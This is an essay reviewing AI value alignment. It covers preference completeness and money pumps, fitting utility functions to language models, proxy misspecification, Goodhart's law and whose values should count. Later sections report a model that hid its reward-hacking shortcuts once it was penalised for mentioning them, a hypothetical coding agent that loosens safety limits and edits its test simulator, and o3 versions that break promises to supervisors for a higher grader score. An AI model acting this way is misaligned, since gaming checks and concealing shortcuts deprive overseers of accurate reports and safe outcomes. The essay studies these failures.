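Gustafsson accepts that the museum pass example is a poor way to exploit anyone, and constructs a stronger one. You hold a plain ticket to Lisbon, which you can't rank against Barcelona, and a pound or two makes no difference to that. A dealer will make up to four offers, stopping as soon as you accept one:

1. Pay £1 and keep Lisbon.
2. Pay £2 and keep Lisbon.
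3. Swap Lisbon for Barcelona.
4. Swap Lisbon for Barcelona and pay £1.

At the fourth offer you might accept or refuse, since you can't rank the results. Refusing the third offer therefore risks paying £1 for Barcelona and can't lead to anything you prefer to Barcelona, so it is prudent to accept. At the second offer you would be choosing between Barcelona and Lisbon at a cost of £2, and since you can't rank those, you might pay. Refusing the first offer therefore risks losing £2 instead of £1 and again can't lead to anything you prefer, so you pay £1 to keep a ticket you already had.

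This works only if you ignore what you have already turned down. Under Thornley's policy, you would refuse the fourth offer because you had turned down Barcelona when it was free, and you would refuse the second because you had turned down the chance to pay only £1. You could then safely refuse everything and keep Lisbon.

Gustafsson considers a similar approach, in which people stick to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it, and agrees that it would block the argument if rationality required it, but doesn't see why it would. By the fourth offer, the free swap to Barcelona is no longer available, and missing it is a sunk cost. If you don't prefer Lisbon to Barcelona at a cost of £1, paying doesn't seem irrational.

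That is a fair point about what rationality requires, but Thornley is asking what capable machines will do, and has the better argument on that question. A machine can follow the policy even if rationality doesn't demand it, because its designers built the policy in or because training favoured behaviour that avoided losses.

Gustafsson also answers the complaint that no finite mind could rank every pair of options. Completeness requires only that you would rank any two options if you compared them, just as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. This answer covers options you haven't compared yet, but not the two cities, which you have compared without finding a ranking.

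### Whether any theorem forces a complete ranking

Writers on AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent that does not maximise expected utility risks choosing a strategy that is worse than another in some respect it cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none that proves this.

Neither von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem nor Savage's implies that an agent that violates an axiom will lose anything. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they apply to people whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability, and they place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that violating the axioms leads to a loss. It shows that a policy maximises expected utility for suitable probabilities exactly when no other policy does better in some circumstances and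 at least as well in all the rest, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity rely on completeness, so they fail if completeness does. This is true of the arguments for the full axioms. But Gustafsson's argument against circular preferences doesn't use completeness, and neither does the argument for a weak version of independence that rules out only outright reversals of preference. An agent with gaps in its preferences could therefore still face pressure to be consistent about the options it does rank.

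A defender of complete preferences could reply that, for any capable agent with gaps in its preferences, somebody could build an equally capable one without gaps, which would probably be simpler because it wouldn't need to remember what it had turned down. That may be a good reason to expect complete preferences in practice, but it is a claim about engineering that no theorem establishes.

### When everything maximises something

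The debate is also less clear than it looks, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes can be whole histories. For example, the $60 the professor pays the dean isn't a loss under a utility function that assigns 1 to the history in which the professor pays it and 0 to every other history.

Gustafsson blocks this by counting two outcomes as the same if rationality requires you to be indifferent between them. So "contract A" and "contract A when you could have kept it for less" are the same outcome, because Gustafsson thinks it is irrational to care about the missed opportunity for its own sake. The money pumps then work, but only for people who share that judgment about what it is rational to care about.

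Whether Thornley's traveller has complete preferences also depends on how we describe the outcomes. No utility function fits the traveller's preferences if outcomes are cities and museum passes, but one fits everything the traveller does if outcomes are whole histories of what the traveller turned down. The two sides could therefore agree about all of the traveller's behaviour and still disagree about whether the traveller maximises utility.

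AI safety writers expect capable machines to be maximisers, and so predict, for example, that they will gather resources and resist being shut down. A machine that tries to maximise the number of factories may well do both. But if we know only that a machine maximises some function of its whole history, we can't predict either behaviour, because the machine might do nothing but twitch.

Researchers can test the claim only if they fix the list of outcomes in advance and check whether a utility function fitted to some choices predicts others. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) makes this point about language models, citing Isaacs's argument that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices proves little.

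### Fitting utilities to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, ran the best-known test of this kind. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, global poverty falling by 10% and an asteroid devastating the Earth, and showed them in pairs to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. These included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. Each model had to choose the outcome it would prefer by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and concentrated on pairs that seemed closely matched.

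They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one point above y on average and both variances are 0.5, a model should choose x 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, it should choose x only 69% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model, by contrast, has no separate variance for each outcome.

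Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and reported several trends as it rose:

- Completeness: the models chose more decisively and gave the same answer more often when the order changed.
- Transitivity: circles among three outcomes became rarer, falling below 1% for the largest models. Someone choosing by coin toss would produce them 25% of the time.
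- Fit: the fitted utilities predicted the models' choices more accurately.
- Lotteries: the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its prizes.

Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's choices from its internal activity, and their predictions were more accurate for larger models. When they asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. They concluded that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

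The low rate of circular preferences is strong evidence that the answers had an order, since arbitrary answers would contain many. The evidence for completeness is weaker because the instructions required the model to pick something, and a decisive answer may only reflect that requirement.

### Ten lives for one

The most widely reported results were exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives saved in different countries and fitted a curve to the utilities for each country,

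U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of lives. Suppose a is 1 for two countries, and b is 2.3 higher for the second. Saving one life in the second country then has the same utility as saving ten in the first, because ln 10 is about 2.3. For GPT-4o, they found that about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives the same as one atheist's. GPT-4o also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

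Exchange rates of this kind magnify small errors. In the example, changing the gap between the two curves by 0.7 would double or halve the rate. The curves fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, so this sensitivity doesn't explain the result away, but the figure of ten is less certain than the order of the countries.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's utilities. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, play six people for each question, whose ages, jobs and incomes came from US census data. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to match the votes. Its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%, and its political bias fell visibly. It chose its highest-utility option on 30.0% of open questions, down from 36.6% before training.

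This shows that ordinary training can change the answers a model gives in such comparisons, including comparisons it wasn't trained on. It is much weaker evidence about citizens' assemblies. The six simulated citizens voted without discussing anything, under instructions that Democrats should not assume far-left views and Republicans should not assume moderate ones, so a real assembly might well have voted differently.

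### When "neither" is an answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison on GPT-4o with the same 11 countries. They averaged ratings instead of fitting curves, but on a four-point scale with no neutral answer they reproduced the general pattern, with some countries ahead of others. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, GPT-4o chose "no preference" every time, so every country scored exactly 0.50.

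Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this. They noted that a model may deny favouring any country when asked directly, but they consider the pattern across many forced choices more revealing. Developers do train models to give even-handed answers, so a model could say "no preference" because it was trained to. But the ranking could equally be a by-product of forcing the model to choose, and neither experiment shows which answer would guide a model making a real decision.

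"No preference" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that two options are tied or that they are unranked. If GPT-4o treats all lives as equal, its preferences can be complete, because completeness allows ties. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports a test of 24 language models in which "equal preference" and "depends" were both available answers. When asked to state their preferences, the models chose one of these two answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Some, such as Qwen-3-8B, mostly chose "depends", which is closer to leaving the options unranked, though it could also mean the question left out something important.

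In the original study, Mazeika and colleagues looked at how models handle close comparisons. Asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. The researchers interpret always answering "A" as a way of expressing indifference, so they count such cases as 50–50. Across many models, this made the fitted utilities considerably more accurate.

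But a gap in GPT-4o's ranking would produce the same answers. If GPT-4o were indifferent between $3,000 and the car, it should prefer $3,100 to the car. If it couldn't rank them, it might keep answering "A" at $3,100 and perhaps at $4,000. The reported example jumps from $3,000 to $10,000, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Counting such cases as 50–50 tends to give the options equal utilities, which assumes without testing that GPT-4o can rank them.

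So the models' preferences may well appear complete because the models were never allowed to answer "neither". Forced choice doesn't explain the lack of circular preferences, because a model forced to choose can still pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. A better test would raise the amount of money in small steps and include "equal" and "can't rank" as separate answers.

The rankings may also depend on how the questions are worded. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into seven languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside software logs. The rankings of the two models they checked barely changed, but every version still required a choice between two options. Khan and colleagues tested other changes in format, using survey questions on social attitudes. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often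 shifted the responses by more than the typical difference between people in different countries.

### Small improvements

Ajayi and colleagues tested newer models with a version of the small-improvement argument. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model's preferences are consistent, it should never choose an outcome less often after an improvement. On average, the models passed this test for 59.5% of the seven-version sequences.

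| Model | Sequences passed without reasoning | Sequences passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

The largest GPT-5.4 model did worse than the middle one, which counts against the claim that consistency simply rises with scale. Letting a model reason first usually helped, and the GPT-5.4 models benefited most. The models could identify the better version of an outcome, choosing the more attractive one in 97.3% of direct comparisons between two versions.

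The test is very strict because one small dip anywhere in a sequence counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8% chance of a dip, only 61% of sequences would pass. Ajayi and colleagues found that a steadily rising curve fitted the results well, so the models generally responded to improvements in the right direction. Models using reasoning passed 89% of sequences about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom.

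A model that ignored improvements would also pass, because its curve would be flat and so would never dip. The test can therefore detect contradictory preferences, but not whether a model has left some outcomes unranked. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score and some of the flattest curves. It may have been very consistent, or the improvements may often have been too small to change its choice, as with Sartre's student.

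*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the original fitting procedure with seven recent models and four subjects, including religion and government policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices on average, so the basic result holds up well. But the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap", meaning that a ranking that predicts a model's answers to questions about preferences may not reliably predict what the model does.

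The fit also gets worse when the questions ask for amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate what a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, they should pay £10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The estimates broke this rule by enough that the researchers concluded no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. A shopping assistant that relied on such estimates could recommend the lamp or the clock depending on which question its designers asked.

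## What happens when the utility function leaves something out

A shopping assistant with perfectly consistent estimates could still buy a dangerous lamp if its utility function covered price and brightness but not fire safety. Value specification means stating what we want precisely enough for a machine to optimise it. This is hard because people care about more things than they can list, and a machine may sacrifice whatever they leave out. The damage depends on what is missing and on how hard the machine optimises.

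### Long descriptions and fragile ones

In 1973 the philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls it one of the most comprehensive lists anyone has suggested. It includes life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, a just distribution of goods, freedom, adventure and a good reputation, and ends with "etc." Hedonists would keep only pleasure, because they think the other items matter only for the pleasure they bring. Anyone who keeps the longer list still has to define its items, for example by saying what makes a distribution just.

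Even small decisions involve many values. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) describes a shopper who cares about a product's price, safety, reliability, looks and sustainability, and about supporting the person who sells it. Even if the shopper could list 24 criteria, they would still have to score each product for elegance and decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. Heylighen adds that people rely on many values without being aware of them, so they can't write those down.

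The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates the problem in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He describes a device that brings about whatever outcome you specify but doesn't understand English. Your mother is inside a burning building, so you ask for the greatest possible distance between her and the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. The wish sounded safe because no human rescuer would consider such plans. You can patch each failure once you think of it, but Yudkowsky argues that you would always need more patches, and that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

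In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky also argues that losing even one of certain human values would make the future worthless, though he doesn't think this is true of every value. For example, a mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.

Even if human values take a very long time to describe, it doesn't follow that a small omission would be disastrous, though the two claims are easy to confuse. *Complexity of value*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, compares fragility to dialling a phone number with nine digits right and one wrong, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. But a phone number is short, whereas a digital photograph takes millions of numbers to describe, and you could change hundreds of them without anyone noticing.

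### Ten units and two goods

Suppose a city has ten units of money to divide between roads (a) and clean water (b). Its true utility is

u = ln a + ln b,

so an extra unit is worth more to whichever has less. The best split is five each. The designers of the city's budgeting software forget about water, and the software maximises a alone. The last column of the table shows a different city, whose utility is √a + √b because b is something people can live without, such as fountains.

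| a | b | Utility if b is water | Utility if b is fountains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 | 4.00 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 | 3.46 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 | 3.26 |
| 10 | 0 | Falls without limit | 3.16 |

Only differences on these scales matter. Raising a from 9 to 9.9 improves the proxy by 10% and lowers the first city's utility by 2.2. Raising it from 9.9 to 9.99 improves the proxy by less than 1% and lowers utility by another 2.3. Most of the harm therefore comes from the last few per cent of optimisation.

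Someone who checked the software's results early might even conclude that the proxy worked. If the city had been spending one unit on roads and nine on water, its utility would have been 2.20. Utility would then rise until the split reached five each, and wouldn't drop below its starting point until road spending passed nine.

In the second city, the loss from leaving b out of the utility function is at most 1.31. Whether an omission is disastrous therefore depends on whether people can do without the missing good.

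Misjudging a weight can do much less harm than leaving something out. If the designers include water but give it 30% of the weight, the software maximises 0.7 ln a + 0.3 ln b. It spends seven units on roads and three on water, for a true utility of 3.04, close to the best possible 3.22. The loss is this small only because the proxy includes diminishing returns. With the weighted sum 0.7a + 0.3b, the software would spend everything on roads, even though the sum includes water.

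### When an omission must end badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A machine with limited resources optimizes a fixed proxy that covers only some of these attributes. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts.

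That needn't be a disaster, as the fountains show. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's utility must eventually fall below any level you care to name if two conditions hold:

- For every utility level u, the set of states that are feasible and have a utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
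- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do that much damage.

Without the compactness condition, the guarantee fails for some proxies. The condition holds, for example, if the attributes contribute separately to utility and cost, the cost per unit of increasing an attribute never gets close to zero, and the extra utility from each attribute, relative to its cost, shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The city without water meets both conditions once we measure the goods by their logarithms, because ln b has no lower limit. The city without fountains fails the second condition, because b can't go below zero.

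One example is a system that recommends videos and articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing, but the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. As the system optimizes this proxy, overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls.

The theorem describes the end result of optimisation but not how soon the harm starts. It also assumes that the proxy stays fixed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that relaxing its assumptions can improve the outcome.

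If the machine leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. Designers would find this hard to arrange, because they would have to protect things they hadn't thought of.

A person can also keep updating the proxy. In the first city, when roads have nine units and water has one, a little extra money does nine times as much good spent on water as on roads. The person could tell the machine to increase b, then stop it when the two are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that such updates reliably raise utility if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. If it might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees against a loss.

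Under the paper's assumptions, combining the two methods leads to the best possible outcome. At each update, the machine trades off only the attributes where extra resources would do the most and the least good, and keeps the rest fixed.

To update the proxy utility function, a person has to notice when something it leaves out, such as water, is running out, and the machine must not obstruct the update. A machine that is uncertain about what people want has some reason to accept correction, but that reason weakens as the machine becomes more confident.

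### Goodhart's law

Leaving something out is one of several ways a proxy can fail. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four kinds of this failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, which could go wrong in all four ways.

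- Regressional: height is only loosely related to skill, so the tallest candidate probably isn't the best player.
- Extremal: the relationship breaks down at the extremes. Someone nearly nine feet tall may have trouble running.
- Causal: changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Thick-soled shoes make a player taller but no better.
- Adversarial: people game the measure. Candidates who know the rule may stand on tiptoe.

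The city without water is an extremal failure, because spending more on roads helps until water becomes scarce.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study when choosing by a flawed measure becomes harmful. They write the measure as

M = G + ξ,

where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. If both follow normal distributions with the same spread, a candidate who scores four points above average is probably about two points above average in reality. The score exaggerates, but a higher score is still better news. If very large errors are more common than very large merits, the highest scores consist mostly of error. Among those scores, a higher one can even mean a lower true value.

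Suppose a typing mistake adds an extra zero to one score in 10,000. If you choose the highest of ten scores, there is a 99.9% chance that none contains the mistake. If you choose the highest of a million, about a hundred contain it, and you will almost certainly pick one of those. The error rate is the same, but searching through more candidates has made the measure useless for finding the best one.

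### Reward models under pressure

A reward model predicts people's judgments of replies, so training a language model against it is a search of the same kind. The best-known early experiment is by Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model, which they called "gold", stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, selected replies that scored well on the smaller models, and then checked the gold scores. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. When they picked the best of many replies, the gold score followed the curve

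gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the selection has moved from the original model's usual replies, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gold score gains one point by d = 2 and has lost it again by d = 4.

Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as a possible cause. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. They also warn that their language models were too weak to manipulate the reward model and that the curves might not hold for stronger ones.

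Optimising a proxy can hide the proxy's failure. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, separate from any production model, that accidentally penalised a model when its reasoning mentioned taking shortcuts. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the task, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. According to results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

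If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The designers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty also rewarded silence about them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as a reason Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The exact figures may not hold for larger runs.

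### How much a designer would have to say

Designers usually respond to such failures by correcting the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that this fails when the machine is sufficiently capable. The paper imagines an electricity company's coding agent, whose reward depends on the number of power cuts and on passing simulated safety tests. Most cuts happen when sensors trigger a protective shutdown, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. The company could forbid both actions once it knew about them, but it couldn't list every such action in advance.

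Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about people's values a safe reward must contain. Their lower bound has the form

bits ≥ D / p.

D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Each outcome has some chance, averaged over the situations a capable machine might face, that the machine could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. If p is small, any one safe outcome will probably turn out to be impossible, so the designer needs to describe a list of about 1/p alternatives. For the coding agent, the paper suggests that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the list could contain millions or billions of outcomes.

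The bound depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. Suppose 1 is the best possible score, the designer needs an average of at least 0.5, and a capable machine with an arbitrary goal would score about 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer needs at least four million bits. Each answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit, so the designer needs at least four million comparisons. A large company could afford that many, but no company could afford the number needed if safe outcomes are as rare as Marklund and colleagues suggest.

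The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives no information about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, but a machine in their model still learns nothing about one group from another. People learn much faster. If you tell a rescuer not to blow up the building, you don't have to add that they shouldn't flood it.

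They also prove that, under a mild condition, a machine with even a very uninformative proxy can do better than one that knows nothing, provided that the designer limits the optimisation enough. Developers already limit optimisation when they stop training early or penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, though a limited machine also achieves less.

### Whether language models have made specification easy

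Unlike Yudkowsky's device, language models can understand English. If you ask a current chatbot how to get your mother out of a burning building, it will tell you to call the fire brigade. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that this should make people more optimistic. Barnett wrote about GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, so the evidence for this part of the argument has become stronger.

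Barnett distinguishes between a machine that can predict human judgments, one that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, and one that acts on those judgments. A machine that only predicts judgments could withhold or misreport them. Barnett claims that GPT-4 came close to the second kind, because it answered moral questions about as reliably as an ordinary person. Developers could then use a model's answers as the utility function they had been unable to write.

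Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, had expected this to be difficult. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Barnett also quotes their colleague Rob Bensinger, who acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. Heylighen likewise thinks people can't program their values explicitly, but that language models absorb them from human writing.

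A trained model already contains a usable description of human values, so a designer no longer has to write one. This is a good answer to the claim that values take too long to describe.

In a preface added to the essay on wishes in 2024, Yudkowsky replied that the essay was about how much a machine's goals must include, not what a machine could predict or understand. A con artist may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do, and use that knowledge to rob the victim. Similarly, a machine could correctly predict that you would hate an explosion and cause one anyway, if its training had rewarded only distance from the building.

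*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes an experiment that is relevant to this reply. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, OpenAI's leaders valued honesty while the automated grader rewarded finishing the task. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

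| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended far more on the documents' description of what the grader rewarded. In a separate example, a user asked for an odd number, but the accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. A late version gave an even number.

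This result supports Yudkowsky's distinction. The late version had information about what OpenAI's leaders wanted, and its written reasoning often made the conflict explicit, but it usually did what the grader rewarded. The result also complicates Heylighen's view that language models pose little danger because they have no drives of their own, since a model can break a promise for a higher score without having a survival instinct.

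The experiment doesn't show that finished products behave this way, because developers normally add safety training. The trend also varied between tests. In the early version, broken promises became much rarer with both sets of documents, probably because all the documents discussed honesty, so the two stages aren't perfectly comparable.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett makes the stronger claim that GPT-4's good behaviour is probably not a pretence but the result of training that generalises well. Barnett accepts that this wouldn't guarantee good behaviour from machines smarter than people. The results from o3 are a reason to doubt even present systems, at least where training rewards a score without also teaching the model to behave well.

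A language model's judgment is also a proxy. It may agree with people about nearly every plan they would normally consider and still approve a few terrible ones, and a machine that searches millions of plans for the highest rating is likely to find them. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better than human judgment, since Yudkowsky's essay treated the judgments to be captured as ones people already have. That reading of the essay seems right, but a human judge would also approve some terrible plans if given millions of persuasive ones to rate. A judge good enough to check a chatbot's single suggestion may therefore be inadequate for guiding a powerful search.

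Barnett is more convincing about describing ordinary values, and Yudkowsky about whether a description is enough. A good judge helps with training because developers can use it as the grader. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model which accurately predicts its grader will score as well as one that shares its developers' aims. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, more training with it can't separate the two, so developers also have to test what a model does when the grader's rewards and their own aims differ.

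## Whose values should count

Even if a grader rewarded exactly what the developers want, other people could still object that nobody consulted them. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we have to ask whose values a system matches, how closely, and what everyone else loses as a result, because it makes little sense to ask whether it matches human values in general.

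Suppose Rosa is running for city council. She asks an assistant to write a different letter to each of 20,000 voters, playing on fears inferred from their shopping and browsing. Many of the voters would be furious if they knew. Who should decide whether the assistant helps her?

### Five candidates

The user's values are the obvious ones to count. People usually know their own lives best, and an assistant that overrode them would be imposing somebody else's values. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) accept that there may be nothing wrong with an assistant following the user's preferences if it can significantly affect only the user, but they add that a system able to shape humanity's future shouldn't depend on one person's whims. Rosa's letters affect 20,000 people besides her.

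Developers can see things that no single user can. Rosa knows about her own campaign, but the developer may know that a thousand campaigns are making the same request, and can consider what would happen if the assistant helped them all. Developers also answer to courts and regulators for their products. But they have commercial interests, and the public can't vote them out.

The people a system affects have a claim to be counted because they bear the risks. LaCroix includes them among its "principals", the people on whose behalf it should act, along with developers and users. For example, some police forces use software that uses past arrests to predict where crime is likely. The software may do just what the police want, while residents of heavily policed districts have the least chance to correct its mistakes. It is hard to decide who is affected and how much say to give them, since Rosa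 couldn't send even an ordinary leaflet if every voter had a veto.

A democratic public could settle the matter by passing a law on political targeting. Everyone would have an equal vote, the losing side would have had a chance to persuade the others, and a later majority could change the law. A company's policy has no comparable authority. But a company may sell the same assistant in a hundred countries, and a majority in any of them can vote to mistreat a minority.

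Past majorities accepted slavery, and present majorities are presumably wrong about something too. That is the best reason to look beyond current opinion to what humanity would want after thinking for longer with better information. But nobody can observe what humanity would want under those conditions.

### Gabriel's three fair procedures

Gabriel asks how people who will go on disagreeing can choose principles fairly, rather than which moral theory is true. Someone who found the true theory still couldn't convince everyone, and building it into a powerful machine would impose it on people who reject it. Gabriel considers three ways of choosing.

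One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people accept for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because rights make people better off. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 codes of AI ethics, which found that the codes converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But people who agree on a word like "fairness" can still disagree about what it requires. The codes are also a poor sample of world opinion, because companies wrote the largest share of them and few came from Africa, South America or Central Asia.

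Most people would say they support free speech, privacy and freedom from manipulation. Rosa can appeal to free speech and her voters can appeal to privacy and freedom from manipulation, so the consensus doesn't settle whether she may send her letters. It does rule out some things, such as threatening voters.

Gabriel takes another procedure from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their moral beliefs or their place in society. You wouldn't know whether you were Rosa, a rival with ten times her budget, or a frightened pensioner who gets one of the letters. You would probably forbid letters that exploit fears the voter never disclosed, and allow letters that are merely tailored to the voter's language or street. This settles more than the consensus did, but the answer depends on how well such letters work, because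 forbidding them protects very few people if they hardly persuade anyone. And since nobody can actually set aside everything they believe, people who imagine the veil may just choose the principles they already favor.

The remaining procedure is social choice, which combines people's actual views, either by calculation or by voting after a debate. Every rule for doing this has flaws, but Gabriel thinks voting can make principles binding in a way that a good argument alone can't. There is some evidence of how people would answer Rosa's question. When OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 2025, many favoured letting its models produce more tailored political content. A vote might therefore permit letters that people behind the veil would forbid.

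So choosing a procedure can amount to choosing an answer. Gabriel suggests combining procedures. One sensible combination would use widely accepted rights to set limits and let people vote within them, though somebody would still have to decide whether Rosa's letters fell within those limits.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004, Yudkowsky introduced coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the best-known proposal for following humanity's considered wishes. A machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would act on the resulting wishes where they agreed.

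Suppose some villagers want to shoot the local owls because they think owls bring bad harvests. If the villagers knew that the owls ate the rats in their grain store, they would want to protect the owls. A machine that followed the villagers' extrapolated volition would therefore leave the owls alone.

Yudkowsky had in mind a machine powerful enough to determine the whole future, and wanted to keep its programmers from deciding for everyone. He also wanted to leave room for moral progress. A machine that locked in majority opinion from 1700 might have preserved slavery, and one that locked in today's could preserve mistakes nobody has noticed. Finally, people would have less reason to fight over the machine if it took everyone's wishes into account.

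The owls are an easy case because the villagers are wrong about a fact. People who disagree about values may not converge, however long they reflect. If one person cares most about liberty and another about equality, learning more about what their commitments imply could drive them further apart. Their conclusions could also depend on which arguments they heard first.

A supporter can reply that CEV acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so it wouldn't impose either view. That safeguard is real, but it might leave the machine with little to offer on the questions people argue about most. Doing nothing also isn't neutral, because Rosa can send her letters if the machine takes no position on them.

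Somebody must also choose whose wishes to extrapolate. Everyone now alive is a natural choice, but that leaves out future people and animals. Extrapolation can't settle the question, because it requires a starting group, and different groups might each approve a different membership. Living people might, on reflection, want to protect everyone they had left out, but that protection would still depend on their goodwill.

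### Letting answers differ

A vote and CEV are both meant to produce a single answer for everyone. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues proposed pluralistic alignment, the idea that AI systems should reflect people's disagreements instead. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) criticises the approach and describes its three forms. Suppose someone asks whether grown children should take in their ageing parents.

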